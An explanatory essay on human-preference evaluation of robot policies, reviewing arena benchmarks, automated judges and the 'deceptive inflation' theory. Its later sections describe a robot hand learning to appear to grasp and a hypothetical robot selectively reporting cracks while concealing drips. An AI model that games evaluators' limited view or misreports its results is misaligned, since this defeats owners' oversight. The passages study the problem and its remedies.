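Researchers have collected head-to-head ratings in much larger numbers. For *RoboArena*, evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies on the same type of robot arm. In each comparison, an evaluator arranged a scene, made up a task and ran two policies in turn without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chose the one they preferred by any criterion they liked, and explained the choice. Evaluators made 612 comparisons and also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts.

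In 11 per cent of comparisons, the evaluator preferred a policy whose progress score was equal to or lower than the other's. One evaluator preferred a policy that put down a cup and returned to its starting pose over one that kept grabbing the cup again. Another preferred a policy that took an object out of a bowl and placed it beside the bowl, because this seemed more natural. Most people would probably agree with both evaluators, so these comparisons reflect shared standards of competence more than personal preferences.

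The team checked its rankings against a reference ranking based on the average progress scores from all 4,284 attempts. Rankings from the pairwise preferences matched this reference better than rankings from a conventional test with fixed tasks. This is good evidence that evaluators' preferences indicate how far policies get with their tasks. But the comparison can't show whether the preferences are right when they differ from progress, because the reference consists of progress scores.

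The ranking model has a similar limitation. It adjusts for task difficulty by treating a win as one policy solving the task while the other fails:

P(A wins) = P(A solves the task) × P(B fails)

If A solves a task 80 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, A wins outright in 40 per cent of comparisons and B in 10 per cent. On an easy task that they solve 99 and 98 per cent of the time, A wins outright in about 2 per cent and B in about 1 per cent, so the comparison reveals little about which is better. This is a sensible way to compare competence, but the model cannot separately explain a preference between two complete successes, such as a detour around the laptop and a path over it.

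*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effort, with 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites over 41 days. Paid operators ran the robots in places such as homes, offices, food courts and factories, testing five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The operators recorded which attempt they preferred, but the main ranking uses task success, adjusted for difficulty.

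The researchers tested how stable this ranking was by repeatedly dividing the sites into two halves and ranking the models separately in each. For a Franka arm and a two-armed robot, the two halves put about 85 per cent of model pairs in the same order. For the SO-101, a cheaper arm, they did so for 59 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. These figures measure agreement between groups of sites, and two people watching the same attempt might agree more or less often.

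No model succeeded in more than 13 per cent of its attempts in any of the six task categories, so operators usually chose between two failures. Their preferences about how a robot carries a full mug can hardly affect the results until robots deliver the mug more often.

*RoboDojo* (2026) has three evaluators independently score each real-robot trial without knowing which policy they are watching, which can reveal disagreement between people. The benchmark then averages their scores, which suits a leaderboard but hides any difference in taste.

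Some studies also ask raters to set their tastes aside. In *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026), participants scored videos from 1 to 5. If a behaviour fitted the instruction, they were supposed to score how well it was executed, regardless of whether they preferred another way of doing the task. This makes scores easier to compare, but it excludes the personal preferences that a household robot has to learn.

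*R2S-Eval* (2026) replaces the human judge with a vision-language model that compares videos from a simulator. Researchers usually check such a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic judges for robots, points out that we can't tell from an agreement rate whether the judge or the human reference was wrong when they disagreed. The rate also applies only to the kind of attempts on which researchers measured it. Suppose one comparison in ten depends on the laptop. A judge that always agrees with people on the other nine and guesses on that one will reach 95 per cent agreement without taking the laptop into account.

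### When evaluators see only part of the scene

Evaluators could all agree and still be wrong. In 2017, people giving feedback on a simulated robot hand misinterpreted its movements, and the hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. From a single camera, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of this problem. Their main examples are software assistants, but the mathematics applies equally to a robot arm. The system has full information about the state of the world, while the person receives only an observation o and forms a belief about what happened. The person then compares two behaviours by their expected value under that belief:

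P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β · (E[G | o] − E[G | o′]))

Here G is the true value of a behaviour, E[G | o] is the value the person expects after seeing o, and σ, as before, turns a difference into a probability. An ordinary learning method assumes that the person saw everything, so it learns how good each behaviour looks to the person and trains the robot to maximise that.

As an invented example, suppose the owner watches from the doorway and the robot can take three routes.

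| Route | True value | Value the owner expects |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the open laptop screen, dripping on the keys | 0 | 6 |
| Behind a cupboard, quick and clean | 7 | 4 |
| In full view, slow and clean | 5 | 5 |

The best route is behind the cupboard, but training on the owner's approval favours the route behind the screen, which the owner overestimates by 6. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and it can happen without any intention to deceive. If somebody closes the laptop so that the screen no longer hides anything, the robot will choose the slow route in full view, giving up 2 units of true value because the owner underestimates the quicker route. They call this overjustification. They prove that when each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises apparent value either is truly optimal or shows at least one of these faults.

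One remedy is to model what the person can see. In the example, the robot could work out that the owner approves of the route behind the screen because they believe the keyboard stayed dry. Lang and colleagues show that if the robot knows how the person forms beliefs, the feedback sometimes determines the true values up to a constant. In other cases the feedback is ambiguous enough to allow very bad behaviour. For instance, if no comparison depends on whether the keyboard is wet, the owner's answers don't show how much that matters. Small experiments support the idea, but a real robot would have to learn the person's beliefs as well as their preferences.

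Designers can also improve the evidence by giving evaluators more camera views, or by letting them inspect the laptop afterwards and revise their rating. These changes preserve the claim that human judgement is the best available evidence, provided people judge in good conditions. They are harder to reconcile with the view that approval defines success, because the owner's approval before the inspection was as real as their later anger.

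*RoboArena* also warns more generally that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people optimise for it. The team thinks this is less likely to affect robots while their performance is still limited, so the problem may grow as robots improve.

### Preferences that are incomplete, change or conflict

Some difficulties would remain even with perfect observation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises four assumptions: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that a system serving one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that a system serving several people should satisfy their combined preferences. Reward learning usually relies on at least two of these.

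A single reward number ranks every pair of options, including pairs that a person can't rank. Suppose somebody can't say whether they would rather the robot risk their laptop or a bowl they inherited. They don't necessarily value the two equally. If the robot offers to pass a little higher above the laptop, they may still have no preference between that path and the one over the bowl. But if the original options had equal reward, the slightly safer laptop path would have to be better than the path over the bowl. Forcing them to choose hides their inability to rank the options, and so does recording a tie as equal reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that allow gaps in the ranking, such as intervals or several separate values.

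Inferring preferences from choices also requires a model of how people choose. In the Boltzmann model, the probabilities depend only on the product β · R, so reversing the signs of both β and R doesn't change any prediction. A person who wants to protect the laptop and usually succeeds makes the same choices as one who wants to ruin it and usually fails. The second explanation is implausible, but the choices alone don't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that favouring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule it out either.

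Preferences change too. Some apparent changes reflect a difference in the situation, as when a person wants the mug low one day and high another, and a robot with the right features can handle these. But after a spill, the same person may want a much wider detour in the same situation, and a designer has to decide whether the earlier ratings still count. Two housemates may also want different things, and averaging their rewards can produce a compromise that neither finds acceptable.

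Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with standards that suit its social role and that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A good household assistant might have to protect people's belongings and let sleeping housemates sleep, even when the person giving the order is in a hurry. Within those limits, it would carry coffee the way its user likes. They also think people should judge whether a behaviour meets a particular norm separately from whether they prefer it overall. On this view, a rubric that asks only about the quality of execution is reasonable, as long as nobody treats the score as a complete evaluation of the behaviour.

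This proposal still depends on human judgement, because people have to agree on the standards and decide whether a robot has met them. They may disagree about the standards as much as about the coffee. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. They also accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Carrying a mug across a kitchen is probably such a task. Agreed standards matter more for a general-purpose home robot that has to choose between one housemate's sleep and another's breakfast.

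Their criticism is compatible with better robot representations, but it changes what they might contain. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they suggest learning evaluative concepts to use in decisions. A robot could then represent whether a movement is careful or considerate, as well as how far the mug is from the laptop. Its designers would have to test whether it applies those words the way its users do.

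### When the robot has noticed something the person hasn't

Suppose the robot detects a crack in the mug that the owner hasn't noticed. If it copies the owner's representation of the task, it will ignore the crack. It could instead act on the crack without telling the owner, perhaps by moving slowly or putting a bowl under the mug, but the owner could reasonably rate this as odd. Both outcomes are unsatisfactory, and matching the owner's representation more closely would only make the first more likely.

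A third option is for the robot to tell the owner about the crack, so that both representations include it. Proposals for robots and people to build a shared representation use this idea. The robot learns what the person cares about, and the person learns what the robot has detected. The target of alignment then changes during the interaction.

The alignment measure ψ illustrates the difference. In an extended version of the earlier example, tilt, closeness to the laptop and a crack can each be 0 or 1, and λ is 0.1. Before the conversation, the owner uses only tilt and closeness. A robot that represents those two features scores −0.2, and one that also represents the crack scores −0.3. Afterwards, the owner uses all three features. The robot that represents the crack still scores −0.3, while the two-feature robot drops to −2.87.

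People and robots already exchange some information of this kind. In one of Merker and colleagues' studies, people gave slightly better demonstrations after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. With language-guided abstraction, people can edit the robot's list of relevant features. These methods change what a person attends to or which features a robot keeps, but they don't test whether a robot can help its user judge the behaviour better by explaining a new hazard.

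Letting the robot influence the standard by which people judge it is risky. Lang and colleagues' theory assumes that what a person observes depends only on the state of the world, so it leaves out systems that report the results of their own actions. A robot that learns from approval might learn to mention cracks when they excuse a slow delivery and to keep quiet about drips. The owner therefore needs a way to check the robot's claims, such as looking at the crack. The robot also has to choose what to report, because few people want a report on every mug.

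Researchers could test a shared representation by having people rate the same behaviour before the robot's explanation, after it, and again after inspecting the mug and the laptop themselves. The ratings people give after the explanation should change little after the inspection if the robot has informed them, but many should change if it has only persuaded them.
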